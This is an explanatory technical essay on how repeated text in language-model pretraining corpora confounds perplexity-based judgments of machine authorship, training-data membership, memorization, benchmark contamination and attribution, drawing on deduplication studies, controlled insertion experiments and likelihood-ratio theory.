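# Why text heavily represented in pretraining corpora confounds provenance and memorization judgments

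## How a text's probability is used as evidence about its origin

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers pretrain the model by running it over a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Many sentences in the corpus occur once, but others occur thousands of times because websites copy them, quote them or fill in the same template. Encyclopedia articles, popular code, software licences and the opening lines of famous novels are heavily represented, and models tend to predict them very well.

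People use a model's predictions as evidence of provenance, meaning where a text came from. A teacher may suspect that a chatbot wrote an essay because a model predicts its wording too easily. A novelist may suspect, for the same reason, that a company trained its model on her book. Text that is heavily represented in pretraining corpora looks suspicious on both counts, no matter who wrote it or which copy the company used.

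### From tokens to perplexity

Language models assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The phrase begins the title of a Douglas Adams novel, and a model whose training data often mentioned the novel would probably give "all" a much higher probability.

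Tokens usually come from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The vocabularies hold between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Most English words end up as one token, while rare words and words in languages with less training text break into several. In one of their examples, a 16-word Spanish sentence takes 33 tokens and its 14-word English translation takes 18.

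To score an existing text, a tester feeds it to the model and records, at each position, the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer, so in practice testers add up the logarithms instead. That sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

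Longer texts still have lower log-likelihoods, simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity removes the effect of length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(x)\right)$$

Take two passages of four tokens each. The model predicts every token of passage A confidently and every token of passage B poorly.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
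|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Product | 0.6156 | 0.0003 |
| Log-likelihood (natural log) | −0.485 | −8.112 |
| Average per token | −0.121 | −2.028 |
| Perplexity | about 1.13 | about 7.6 |

These perplexities can be read as the number of equally likely options at each step. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses a toy language whose only words are three colours. If each colour is equally likely at every step, any sequence has a perplexity of 3. If red has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the sequence "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, although three colours are still available. Passage B is therefore about as hard to predict as a series of picks among seven or eight equally likely tokens, while passage A leaves hardly any choice.

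Researchers report the same quantity under several names. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, while some papers instead report the average probability per token (about 0.89 for passage A). *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorization, notes that these measures all rank texts identically, so it doesn't matter which one a test uses.

A text's perplexity depends on the model, the tokenizer, and how much preceding text the model can condition on. Hugging Face's software guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores one set of Wikipedia articles with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Cutting the articles into separate blocks gives a perplexity of 19.44. Letting the blocks overlap, so that nearly every token has at least 512 others before it, lowers the perplexity to 16.44. A cutoff chosen under the first procedure would therefore mean something different under the second.

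Computing the score requires the model's probabilities for a text that the tester supplies, and many commercial services do not return them. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, can obtain them through only two providers, according to its documentation page *Perplexity*. Outsiders testing a closed model often have to score the text with another model and hope that the two behave alike.

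### Five questions, one score

People bring five different questions to scores of this kind.

1. Did a machine write this? Programs that generate text mostly pick likely tokens, so their output tends to have low perplexity under the model that wrote it, and often under other models too. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, state the question as a choice between two sources for the text: human writing in general, or the model.

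2. Was this text in the training data? Researchers call the attempt to answer this membership inference, and they call texts inside the training data members and texts outside it non-members. Koike and colleagues state it as a choice between two training runs, one on a random set of documents and one on the same set plus the text in question.

3. Has the model memorized it? Here the tester wants to know whether the model has stored the particular passage, beyond a general skill at passages like it. *AttenMIA* (2026) includes perplexity among the scores it compares for this purpose, on the reasoning that a lower value marks text as more familiar to the model and so as possibly memorized.

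4. Were the test questions in the training data? Developers measure their models with public exams such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. The exams are on the web and the training data comes largely from the web, so questions can leak from one into the other. The name for this is contamination. A simple check, which *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) uses as a baseline, computes the perplexity of each test question and labels those below a cutoff as contaminated.

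5. Which data produced this output? This is data attribution, and the tester starts from something the model has generated. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, pick out stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9, then search the training corpus for the same six-token runs.

The question about machine authorship relies on how models generate text, while the other four rely on how they learn. At each position in the training text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. Training on a passage should therefore raise the probability the model assigns to it. But a high probability doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data.

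### From a score to a verdict

To turn a perplexity of 1.13 into a yes-or-no answer, someone has to choose a threshold. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) describe membership tests as computing a score from the text and the model, then applying a threshold to get a prediction. Detectors of machine-written text can work the same way.

Any threshold produces errors in both directions. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the test wrongly flags. If a detector flags 20 out of 1,000 essays that people wrote, its false-positive rate is 2 percent. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but lets more machine-written essays through. Which error matters more depends on how the test is used. A test that can lead to a student losing a degree needs a far lower false-positive rate than one that sorts web pages.

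Researchers who want to judge a score without choosing a threshold usually report the area under the curve (AUC). Google's *Classification* course page explains it as the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1.0 means every positive ranks above every negative, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to rank negatives above positives.

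Both figures are averages over the texts the tester happened to collect, so they can look good even when the detector fails on the texts that matter here. Suppose a trial uses 1,000 machine-written essays and 1,000 human texts, ten of which are famous passages. If the detector ranks every machine-written essay above the 990 ordinary human texts but below the ten famous passages, its AUC is 0.99. A suitable threshold then catches every machine-written essay at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but it also misclassifies all ten famous passages.

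### What a low perplexity leaves open

Suppose a publisher takes a page from its own edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, scores it with a company's model, and gets a perplexity close to 1. Taken alone, this result has at least four possible explanations.

- The company trained the model on this copy, the publisher's own file.
- The company trained it on other copies: a free online edition, a study guide, a page of quotations.
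- The genre is predictable. This is a weak explanation for Austen and a strong one for a software licence or a weather report, which a model can predict well without any sight of the particular document.
- A model wrote the text.

For a novel from 1813, the date alone rules out the last of these explanations, and the perplexity contributes nothing. With an anonymous essay, no such evidence is available. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when a chatbot recites a passage that it learned from several copies.

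Researchers have noticed that text can have high probability for reasons other than memorization. Naseh and Mireshghallah warn that a membership test can easily confuse machine-generated text with memorized text, because the model assigns high probability to both. *TRAP* describes a similar weakness in a plain loss threshold, which cannot distinguish text that is easy for any model to predict from text that is easy because the model was trained on it. Wuhrmann and colleagues sort low-perplexity passages by their number of exact matches in the training data, and they need one category for passages with no match and another for legal disclaimers and web-page code, which match in a great many places.

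### The number of copies as a confound

A confound is a factor that affects a test's score but is not what the test is meant to measure. The number of copies of a text in the training data is a confound for tests based on perplexity, because additional copies raise the text's probability whichever of the four explanations is true.

Other copies of a novel in the training data raise the probability a model assigns to it, and they account for the whole effect if the company never trained on the publisher's file. A genre is often predictable because its documents share stock sentences, which the model has learned from their many repetitions. A well-known quotation lowers an essay's perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote the essay. A very high probability is therefore good evidence that something made the wording easy to predict, and copying is always one possible cause.

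The error depends on the question being asked. A detector of machine writing can misclassify human writing, and detectors have flagged the US Constitution. A contamination check can wrongly flag an exam question as contaminated because it opens with a famous speech. Attribution is difficult because thousands of documents contain the same words and the probability does not distinguish between them.

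Counting the copies would only partly solve the problem. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, argues that the sentences with the most copies are the famous ones, so a test cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effects of other traits that famous sentences share. A line that people have quoted for two centuries may be unusually easy to predict for reasons other than how often it appeared in the training data.

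### Presence and contribution

When a wording has a thousand copies in the training data, the low perplexity that results correctly suggests that the wording occurred there. The same copies confound any claim that one particular copy was included, because the others could account for the low perplexity. Many disputes about training data shift from one of these claims to the other.

The claim of presence is that the wording occurred in the training data at least once. Anyone with access to the corpus can check this by searching it, without running the model. Nik Khah recommends treating membership as a dose, because a sentence may occur once, fifty times or ten thousand times, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

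The claim of contribution is that a particular source made a difference: without it, the model would behave differently. For a source *s* in a training corpus *D*, and a text *x*, the difference can be written as

$$\log P_{D}(x) - \log P_{D \setminus s}(x)$$

The first term comes from a model trained on the whole corpus, and the second from a model trained the same way on everything except *s*. Training is partly random, so a careful comparison would average over several runs of each. Counterfactual memorization, explained in the next section, applies this idea to single documents. The second model usually does not exist, and building it requires another training run.

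A corpus can contain a wording even though a given source of it contributes almost nothing to the model's predictions. If the corpus holds 5,000 copies of a speech and one came from a newspaper's archive, removing the archive would leave 4,999 copies and hardly change the model's predictions for the speech. A source can also contribute to an output whose wording it doesn't contain. For example, a model may learn a fact from a textbook and later state it in different words.

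Tools that search a training corpus show whether it contains a given text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one called OLMoTrace for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. It takes a model's answer and displays training documents that contain the same runs of words. Liu and colleagues caution against reading those documents as the cause of the answer. The caution applies more strongly to perplexity, because a text's probability does not identify any document that contains it.

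## What repeated text does to a model's predictions

Text repeats in training data because websites copy one another and because developers deliberately train on some sources several times. Developers' cleaning removes only some of the copies. A model's predictions depend on a passage's effective count, which is the total number of times training runs over it, across all its copies and all passes through the data.

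### How text comes to be repeated

Developers decide how much of each source in a corpus to use. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, it drew more often on the sources it considered better. English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 0.6 percent, but made up 3 percent of the training text. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the filtered web crawl only 0.44 times, so more than half of the crawl went unused. A Wikipedia article therefore had nearly eight times the exposure of an average page from the crawl, not counting copies of the article elsewhere.

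The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an open corpus of 825 GiB, also repeats some sources more than others. One full run through it includes three passes over Wikipedia, two and a half over Project Gutenberg's old books, and one over GitHub code and ordinary web pages.

Recent recipes can differ considerably. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI built the third generation of its OLMo models. The developers trained many small models on different mixtures of sources, fitted equations that predict test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. They capped repetition at about four to seven passes. This procedure favored code and mathematics, while Wikipedia received less than one full pass.

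| Passes over each source | GPT-3 (2020) | The Pile (2021) | Olmo 3 pretraining (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 (with Wikibooks) |
| General web pages | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.55 on average |
| Code | no separate source | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | no separate source | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | no separate source | no separate source | 4.5 |

The Olmo 3 column shows the tokens in the final mix divided by the tokens in the pool. The figure for web pages is an average, and repetition varies widely between pages. The developers sorted pages by topic and by an automatic quality score, then repeated the best up to seven times. In the paper's example, the worst 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. The score comes from a classifier whose examples of good text include conversations with chatbots, so pages that read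 like a chatbot's answer are probably repeated more than most.

Many copies arise without any decision by a developer. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examined four public datasets and found near-duplicates in all of them, from 0.39 percent of the articles in a Wikipedia dataset to 13.63 percent of the pages in RealNews, a collection of news stories. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several sites. Templates produced other duplicates. In C4, a cleaned web crawl, advertisements for different flights used the same paragraph with only the places and dates changed, and one cluster contained 250,933 near-identical pages. Wikipedia's low figure suggests that encyclopedia text becomes heavily represented mainly because other sites copy it and developers give it extra weight in training.

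Programmers copy even more literally. To change someone else's project on GitHub, a developer usually makes a fork, a complete copy of the repository. Many source files also open with the same licence notice. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that code snippets and open-source licences were among the passages that every model in one family could reproduce word for word, including the smallest, with 125 million parameters.

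Machine rephrasing is a newer way for a model to see the same content repeatedly, and a count of exact copies would miss much of this exposure. After pretraining, Olmo 3 is trained on another 100 billion tokens, much of it text that other models wrote. For one dataset in this stage, the developers had the model Qwen2.5 write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. This dataset has 3.0 billion tokens, more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in pretraining. Another dataset has 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten high-scoring pages from FineMath, the collection of mathematical web pages that pretraining had already repeated more than four times.

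### Why deduplication leaves repeated passages

Developers remove duplicates on a large scale. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* started from 38.7 billion web pages. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. The near-copy step used MinHash, which computes a short fingerprint of the word sequences in each document and compares fingerprints to estimate how much two documents overlap. A final step deleted long repeated passages within the remaining pages, removing another 14 percent of the text.

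Deduplication that compares whole documents misses shared quotations. If two 2,000-word essays quote the same 50-word sentence, the quotation is 2.5 percent of each, far too little for the essays to count as a match. *GneissWeb* (2025), a recipe for cleaning web data, gives this as one reason repeated passages get past document-level deduplication. It adds that a single page may combine sections from several others.

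Lee and colleagues measured how much repeated text such methods miss. The makers of C4 had already removed duplicate paragraphs, but 7.18 percent of its tokens were in strings of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once. One 61-word passage of advice on wedding design occurred 61,036 times.

Deleting the repeated passages themselves works better, but the method needs a minimum passage length. Olmo 3's developers deleted repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, about 80 English words. The preamble to the US Constitution has 52 words and about 330 characters, so a quotation of it in an otherwise original page would stay. The developers also split the data into 57 parts, searched each separately and kept at least one copy of every repeated string, so even a long passage could survive in all 57. The sevenfold repetition of the best pages comes after this cleaning, so it also repeats any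 quotations in them.

### Counting the copies that remain

Reading through trillions of tokens to count what is left would be too slow, so search tools build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the list for "banana" is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3, because the sorted order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Entries that begin with the same string are next to each other, so a program can count a string of any length by finding only the first and last of them. In "banana", entries 4 and 2 begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice.

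In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes for four open corpora that total 5 trillion tokens, including the Pile and C4. Their tool counts a string's occurrences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

The same counts yield a simple language model. To estimate the probability of a token *w* after a context *c*, it divides two counts:

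$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

For *c*, the program uses the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Liu and colleagues tested this on human-written documents after removing training documents that overlapped too much with them. The formula gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 for 47 percent of tokens, and for more than 75 percent of tokens where the matching context was at least 15 tokens long. Long strings that recur tend to continue in the same way, so a program can often predict the next token by counting alone.

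A count of exact strings misses any copy with a changed comma or a different spelling. It also ignores how often each source is used in training. Suppose a sentence from Wikipedia has 40 further copies on web pages. Under GPT-3's weights, it would appear in training about 21 times (3.4 + 40 × 0.44). The web copies would account for more than four-fifths of those appearances, even though GPT-3's training strongly favoured Wikipedia.

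### How copies affect verbatim output

Memorization has no universally accepted definition, according to a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. Many studies look for verbatim reproduction of training passages. Getting a model to reproduce a passage this way is called extraction. Two studies from 2022, one with prompts and one without, measured how verbatim reproduction depends on the number of copies of a passage in the training data.

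Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They grouped passages by how many times each appeared in the Pile, from 2 to about 900, and tested 1,000 passages of each length in each group. The share that the models completed correctly rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points. At 100 copies, the 2.7-billion-parameter model correctly completed 53.6 percent of passages when given a 150-token prompt.

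Carlini and colleagues tested how many of these passages a model could complete without having memorized them by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

The pattern has exceptions. T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. For passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, deduplication cut the share that a model memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 percent, but it made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication had left near-copies behind.

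Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text without prompts from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared. A string with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. They did not establish the cause, but the difference need not reflect a dramatic change in any single prediction, because in a string of 25 tokens, raising each token's probability by about a third multiplies the string's probability by about 1,000. Doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled the output of training strings at every copy count.

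Both studies relied on copies that the corpora happened to contain. Passages with hundreds of copies tend to be licences, templates and advertisements, which differ from other text in more than how often they appear. Nik Khah raises the same difficulty about famous sentences, and researchers cannot fully remove it by observing existing corpora.

### What controlled insertions add

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how many copies of a text a model trained on. They trained pairs of models on the same web corpus and added texts such as book passages, biographies and exam questions for one model in each pair. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. Beforehand they deleted 7,540 documents that matched one of these texts, so the number of insertions is close to the true number of copies. The main models have 1 billion or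 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference between texts with 64 copies and texts with none must come from the copies.

The table below gives the AUC of a plain loss score for the model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC here is the chance that the model predicts a randomly chosen inserted text better than a randomly chosen text of the same type that the researchers left out.

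| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a single copy, the score is close to chance, and with 64 copies the separation is nearly perfect. The three columns differ in between. At 16 copies, the model separates biographies much better than book passages, so the kind of text matters as well as the number of copies.

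The effect of a given number of copies also varies across models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies produced weaker memorization in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token corpus, and that the larger model memorized at lower counts than the smaller one. Timing also had a strong effect. The finished model had not memorized the insertions when they all fell in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they all fell in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A figure such as "memorized at 100 copies" therefore applies only to one model and one training run. The timing result also gives some reason to expect that material from a late stage of training, such as Olmo 3's questions about Wikipedia, affects the model more than its token count suggests.

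Whether a model appears to have memorized a passage also depends on the measurement. For passages from Wikipedia, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant difference at 4 copies, while a test for verbatim reproduction showed one only at 16. Two researchers could therefore measure correctly at 4 copies and still disagree about whether the model had memorized the text.

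Wei and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books on Project Gutenberg. They expected the models to memorize popular books better because other pages in the corpus would discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. This suggests that exact copies of a passage matter much more than the fame of its book. The test is weaker evidence about the most famous lines, since the researchers sampled passages from each book and dropped short texts that matched too many documents in the corpus.

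In another experiment, some Hubble models trained on several paraphrases of each biography instead of exact duplicates. They could still supply personal details about the people. At high copy counts, when the prompt gave only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was more accurate than the one trained on exact duplicates. Paraphrases can therefore teach a model the content of a source without repeating its sentences.

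### A counting model

A small calculation shows why a text can be very easy to predict while no single copy of it matters. Take a context that always continues in the same way in the training data. The plain ratio of counts would give that continuation a probability of 1 after a single occurrence, which is far too confident. Suppose instead that a model starts with a probability of 1 percent for the continuation and holds to it as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier observations. After *n* occurrences, the probability is

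$$P(n) = \frac{n + 0.1}{n + 10}$$

The table gives this probability and how much its natural logarithm falls when someone removes copies and retrains the model. The drop is in nats, like the log-likelihoods above.

| Copies (*n*) | Probability | Cost of removing one copy | Cost of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | | |
| 1 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.053 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.0009 | 4.51 |
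| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.00001 | 4.60 |

Removing the only copy of a text lowers the log-probability of the prediction by 2.30 nats. Removing one copy out of 1,000 lowers it by about 0.00001 nats, because the other 999 support the same prediction. Removing all 1,000 lowers it by about 4.6 nats.

The drops in log-probability from removing single copies do not sum to the copies' combined contribution. If an auditor removed each of the 1,000 copies in turn, restoring it before removing the next, the 1,000 drops would sum to about 0.01 nats, roughly 0.2 percent of what the copies contribute together. Even a dominant source can look unimportant in a removal test. If one archive holds 900 of the 1,000 copies, removing it leaves 100 copies elsewhere, and the log-probability falls by only 0.08 nats.

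The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real model. It treats every copy alike, whereas the Hubble results show that timing and corpus size matter. It leaves out paraphrases, which can support a prediction without matching the text. It also gives the first copy a large effect, while in the Hubble table one copy hardly changes the score. In a real model, the steepest gains may come only after several copies, and removing one of ten could then matter more than removing the only one. The calculation depends on the fact that a probability cannot rise above 1. This is also true in real models, so once a passage is almost certain, another copy can add very little.

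### Removing one document at a time

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of removing single documents from real training sets. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* in a dataset *D* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

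Here *S* is a random subset of the dataset, and *A(S)* is the model trained on it. *M* is the model's accuracy on the document *x*, measured as the share of tokens for which its first choice is correct. 𝔼 is the average over random subsets and training runs. The score is therefore the average accuracy of models trained on the document minus the average accuracy of models that were not.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets: RealNews, C4 and the English part of a Wikipedia dataset. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs, or passes, on a random quarter of the dataset's first 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300 or so. This let the researchers use the same 400 models to score every document instead of training separate models for each one.

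Most high-scoring text was unusual, such as pages in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages. A news report in capitals scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised a model's accuracy by 65 percentage points. Reports of specific events often had intermediate scores. Pages from templates scored low. Two near-identical notices about stock options, which differed in little more than the company, date and prices, each scored about 0.036. Pages about individual US ZIP codes and formulaic Wikipedia descriptions of small places in Virginia also scored low.

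Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents in RealNews with at least one near-duplicate. Among these, a document's memorization score tended to fall as its number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). The two studies from 2022 measured memorization by generation and found that it rises with the number of copies.

The negative correlation comes from how the experiment distributes the copies. Leaving a document out of a training set does not remove its near-duplicates, each of which has a one-in-four chance of being in the set. If a document has ten near-duplicates, a model trained without the document has about a 6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of having trained on none of them. If it has 100, a model trains on about 26 versions of the text on average when the document is included and about 25 when it is not. Under the counting model, the difference between 26 and 25 copies is 0.011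 nats, compared with 2.30 for a document without copies.

So both results are right, and the counting model shows why. As the number of copies grows, the continuation becomes more probable, which generation tests detect. Removing any one copy then lowers that probability by less, so counterfactual memorization falls. Generation tests bear on whether the wording was in the training data, while counterfactual memorization measures what one document contributes given the rest of the dataset. A model may recite a licence perfectly even though each copy has a counterfactual memorization score near zero. To measure the contribution of the licence text as a whole, an experimenter would have to include or exclude all its copies together.

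However, a document can score low without having copies, either because any model predicts it well or because it is so garbled that even the models trained on it predict it badly. The correlation of −0.39 is moderate, and Zhang and colleagues note that the score mainly distinguishes among documents with few duplicates.

The size of the scores is also specific to this experiment. Developers of large models usually make far fewer than 60 passes over most of their data. With 60 epochs, even a document without copies has an effective count of 60, close to the 64 at which the Hubble model separated inserted texts almost perfectly. The training sets here were also much smaller. The models began to overfit after about five epochs, and the scores kept growing with further training. A single pass would probably produce much lower scores for unique documents. However, larger models memorize from fewer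 copies, which would tend to raise the scores. The negative correlation is more likely than any particular score to carry over to large models, since it arises whenever the other copies stay in the data.

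## Why the tests need to know how common a text is

Measuring counterfactual memorization takes many models. Most testers have only one, so they have to find another way to estimate how probable the text would have been if the model had not trained on it. Koike and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, membership tests and detectors of machine writing both depend on the text's probability in human writing.

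### One ratio for two tests

Write $P_M(x)$ for the probability that a model assigns to a text *x*, and $P_Q(x)$ for the text's probability in human writing. The best score for either test is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

For detection, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). When a tester must choose between two fully specified explanations, dividing the data's probability under one by its probability under the other gives a test that catches at least as many true cases as any other test with the same false-positive rate. Here the explanations are that the model wrote the text and that a person did.

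Suppose a model and human writers each produce a certain sentence with a probability of one in a billion. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the sentence is no evidence about who wrote it. Another sentence has a probability of one in a trillion under the model and one in 100 trillion in human writing. Its ratio is 100, which is evidence that the model wrote it, even though the model is a thousand times less likely to produce it than the first sentence.

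In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how little common wording helps a detector. They compared human news text with continuations by Llama 3 and scored both with another model, GPT-J. At the least predictable 15 percent of positions in each text, the machine-written tokens had 9.69 times the probability of the human ones, but at highly predictable positions the factor was only 1.38. People and models use the same stock phrases, so those phrases dilute the evidence when a detector averages over all tokens.

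The proof for membership needs stronger assumptions. Koike and colleagues treat the training set as *N* texts drawn at random from human writing. They also assume the model has unlimited capacity and fits this set perfectly, so it gives each text a probability equal to that text's share of the set. If *k* of the *N* texts are copies of *x*, then $P_M(x) = k/N$.

Let *q* stand for $P_Q(x)$. If nobody deliberately added *x*, the number of copies *K* follows a binomial distribution, Binomial(*N*, *q*), like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. If somebody did add it, one of the *N* places is already taken and chance fills the others, so *K* follows 1 + Binomial(*N* − 1, *q*). Dividing the probability of seeing *k* copies in the second case by its probability in the first gives

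$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}} = \frac{k}{Nq} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

The numerator *k* is the number of copies in the training set, and *Nq* is the number expected by chance. An appendix to the paper shows that the tester can ignore the counts of all other texts, because once *k* is known, those counts have the same distribution whether or not somebody added *x*.

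Real models are far from meeting these assumptions. A perfectly fitted model would assign zero probability to every text outside its training set, but a real one assigns some probability even to sentences nobody has written. Koike and colleagues note that the ratio approaches the optimum only as the number of training passes over the data grows. Developers typically make about one pass, and other scores may work better in that case. The theorem is more useful as an account of what the tests are meant to measure than as a guarantee about any particular test.

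### How visible one added copy is

The two binomial distributions also show how hard it is to detect one added copy of a common text. The table below uses the Poisson approximation, which is accurate when *N* is large and *q* is small. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of added copies that a test catches and the share of other cases that it correctly clears, and guessing gives 50 percent.

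| Copies expected anyway (*Nq*) | Average ratio without the added copy | Average ratio with it | Standard deviation of the ratio | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 101 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 68% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0001 | 0.01 | 50.2% |

When 0.01 copies are expected, a test can treat any copy as proof that somebody added the text, and it will be wrong in only about 1 percent of the cases where nobody did. When 100 are expected, the actual number often varies by ten in either direction, so one added copy is hard to detect. The best rule is to answer "added" whenever the count exceeds 100, which catches 51 percent of the added copies but also flags 47 percent of the cases where nobody added one. If the false-positive rate must stay at 1 percent, the best possible test catches only about 1.3 percent of the added copies.

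In the previous section's calculation, a single copy of a common text mattered little because it barely changed the model's prediction. Here the tester can work out the exact number of copies from the model's probabilities, but the test still fails because the tester doesn't know how many there would have been otherwise.

Under the same assumptions, presence is easy to establish because any probability above zero is enough. If 100 copies are expected, we can be practically certain the text is present without running a test.

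### When developers repeat a source

Koike and colleagues assume that the training set is a random sample of human writing. This assumption fails when developers train on some sources more often than others. The paper does not discuss this case, but its model can be extended to cover it.

Suppose a developer's weighting multiplies a source's share of the training text by *w*, and all copies of a sentence come from that source. The ratio becomes *wk*/(*Nq*). Its average is *w* if nobody added the copy in question and only slightly higher if somebody did. GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia five times its share of the available text, so *w* is 5 if the available text is representative of human writing. A stock sentence from Wikipedia with 100 expected copies would then have an average ratio of 5 without the added copy and at most 5.05 with it.

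For a text with 100 expected copies and no extra weight, a threshold of about 1.24 gives a false-positive rate near 1 percent. The test would flag the Wikipedia sentence almost every time, because the sentence would fall below that threshold only if fewer than 25 copies turned up where 100 were expected. A tester who knew *w* could divide by it, but that would only bring balanced accuracy back to 52 percent.

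The same weighting affects detection differently. A model that reproduces human writing in these proportions produces the sentence five times as often as people do, so a ratio of 5 is correct. But that ratio is a poor basis for accusing someone who copied the sentence from Wikipedia by hand.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show a similar problem in a real model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B after replacing 0.135 percent of the tokens with their own documents. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty. The institute's original run used otherwise identical data, so it served as a control without the inserted documents.

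About 90 percent of the inserted tokens came from research papers on arXiv, a preprint server. Training on such a paper once raised its log-likelihood by 0.023 nats per token more than that of its held-out partner. But the held-out papers also gained 0.042 nats per token over the twin, because the model had trained on more papers of that kind. This gain, which all the papers shared, was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper.

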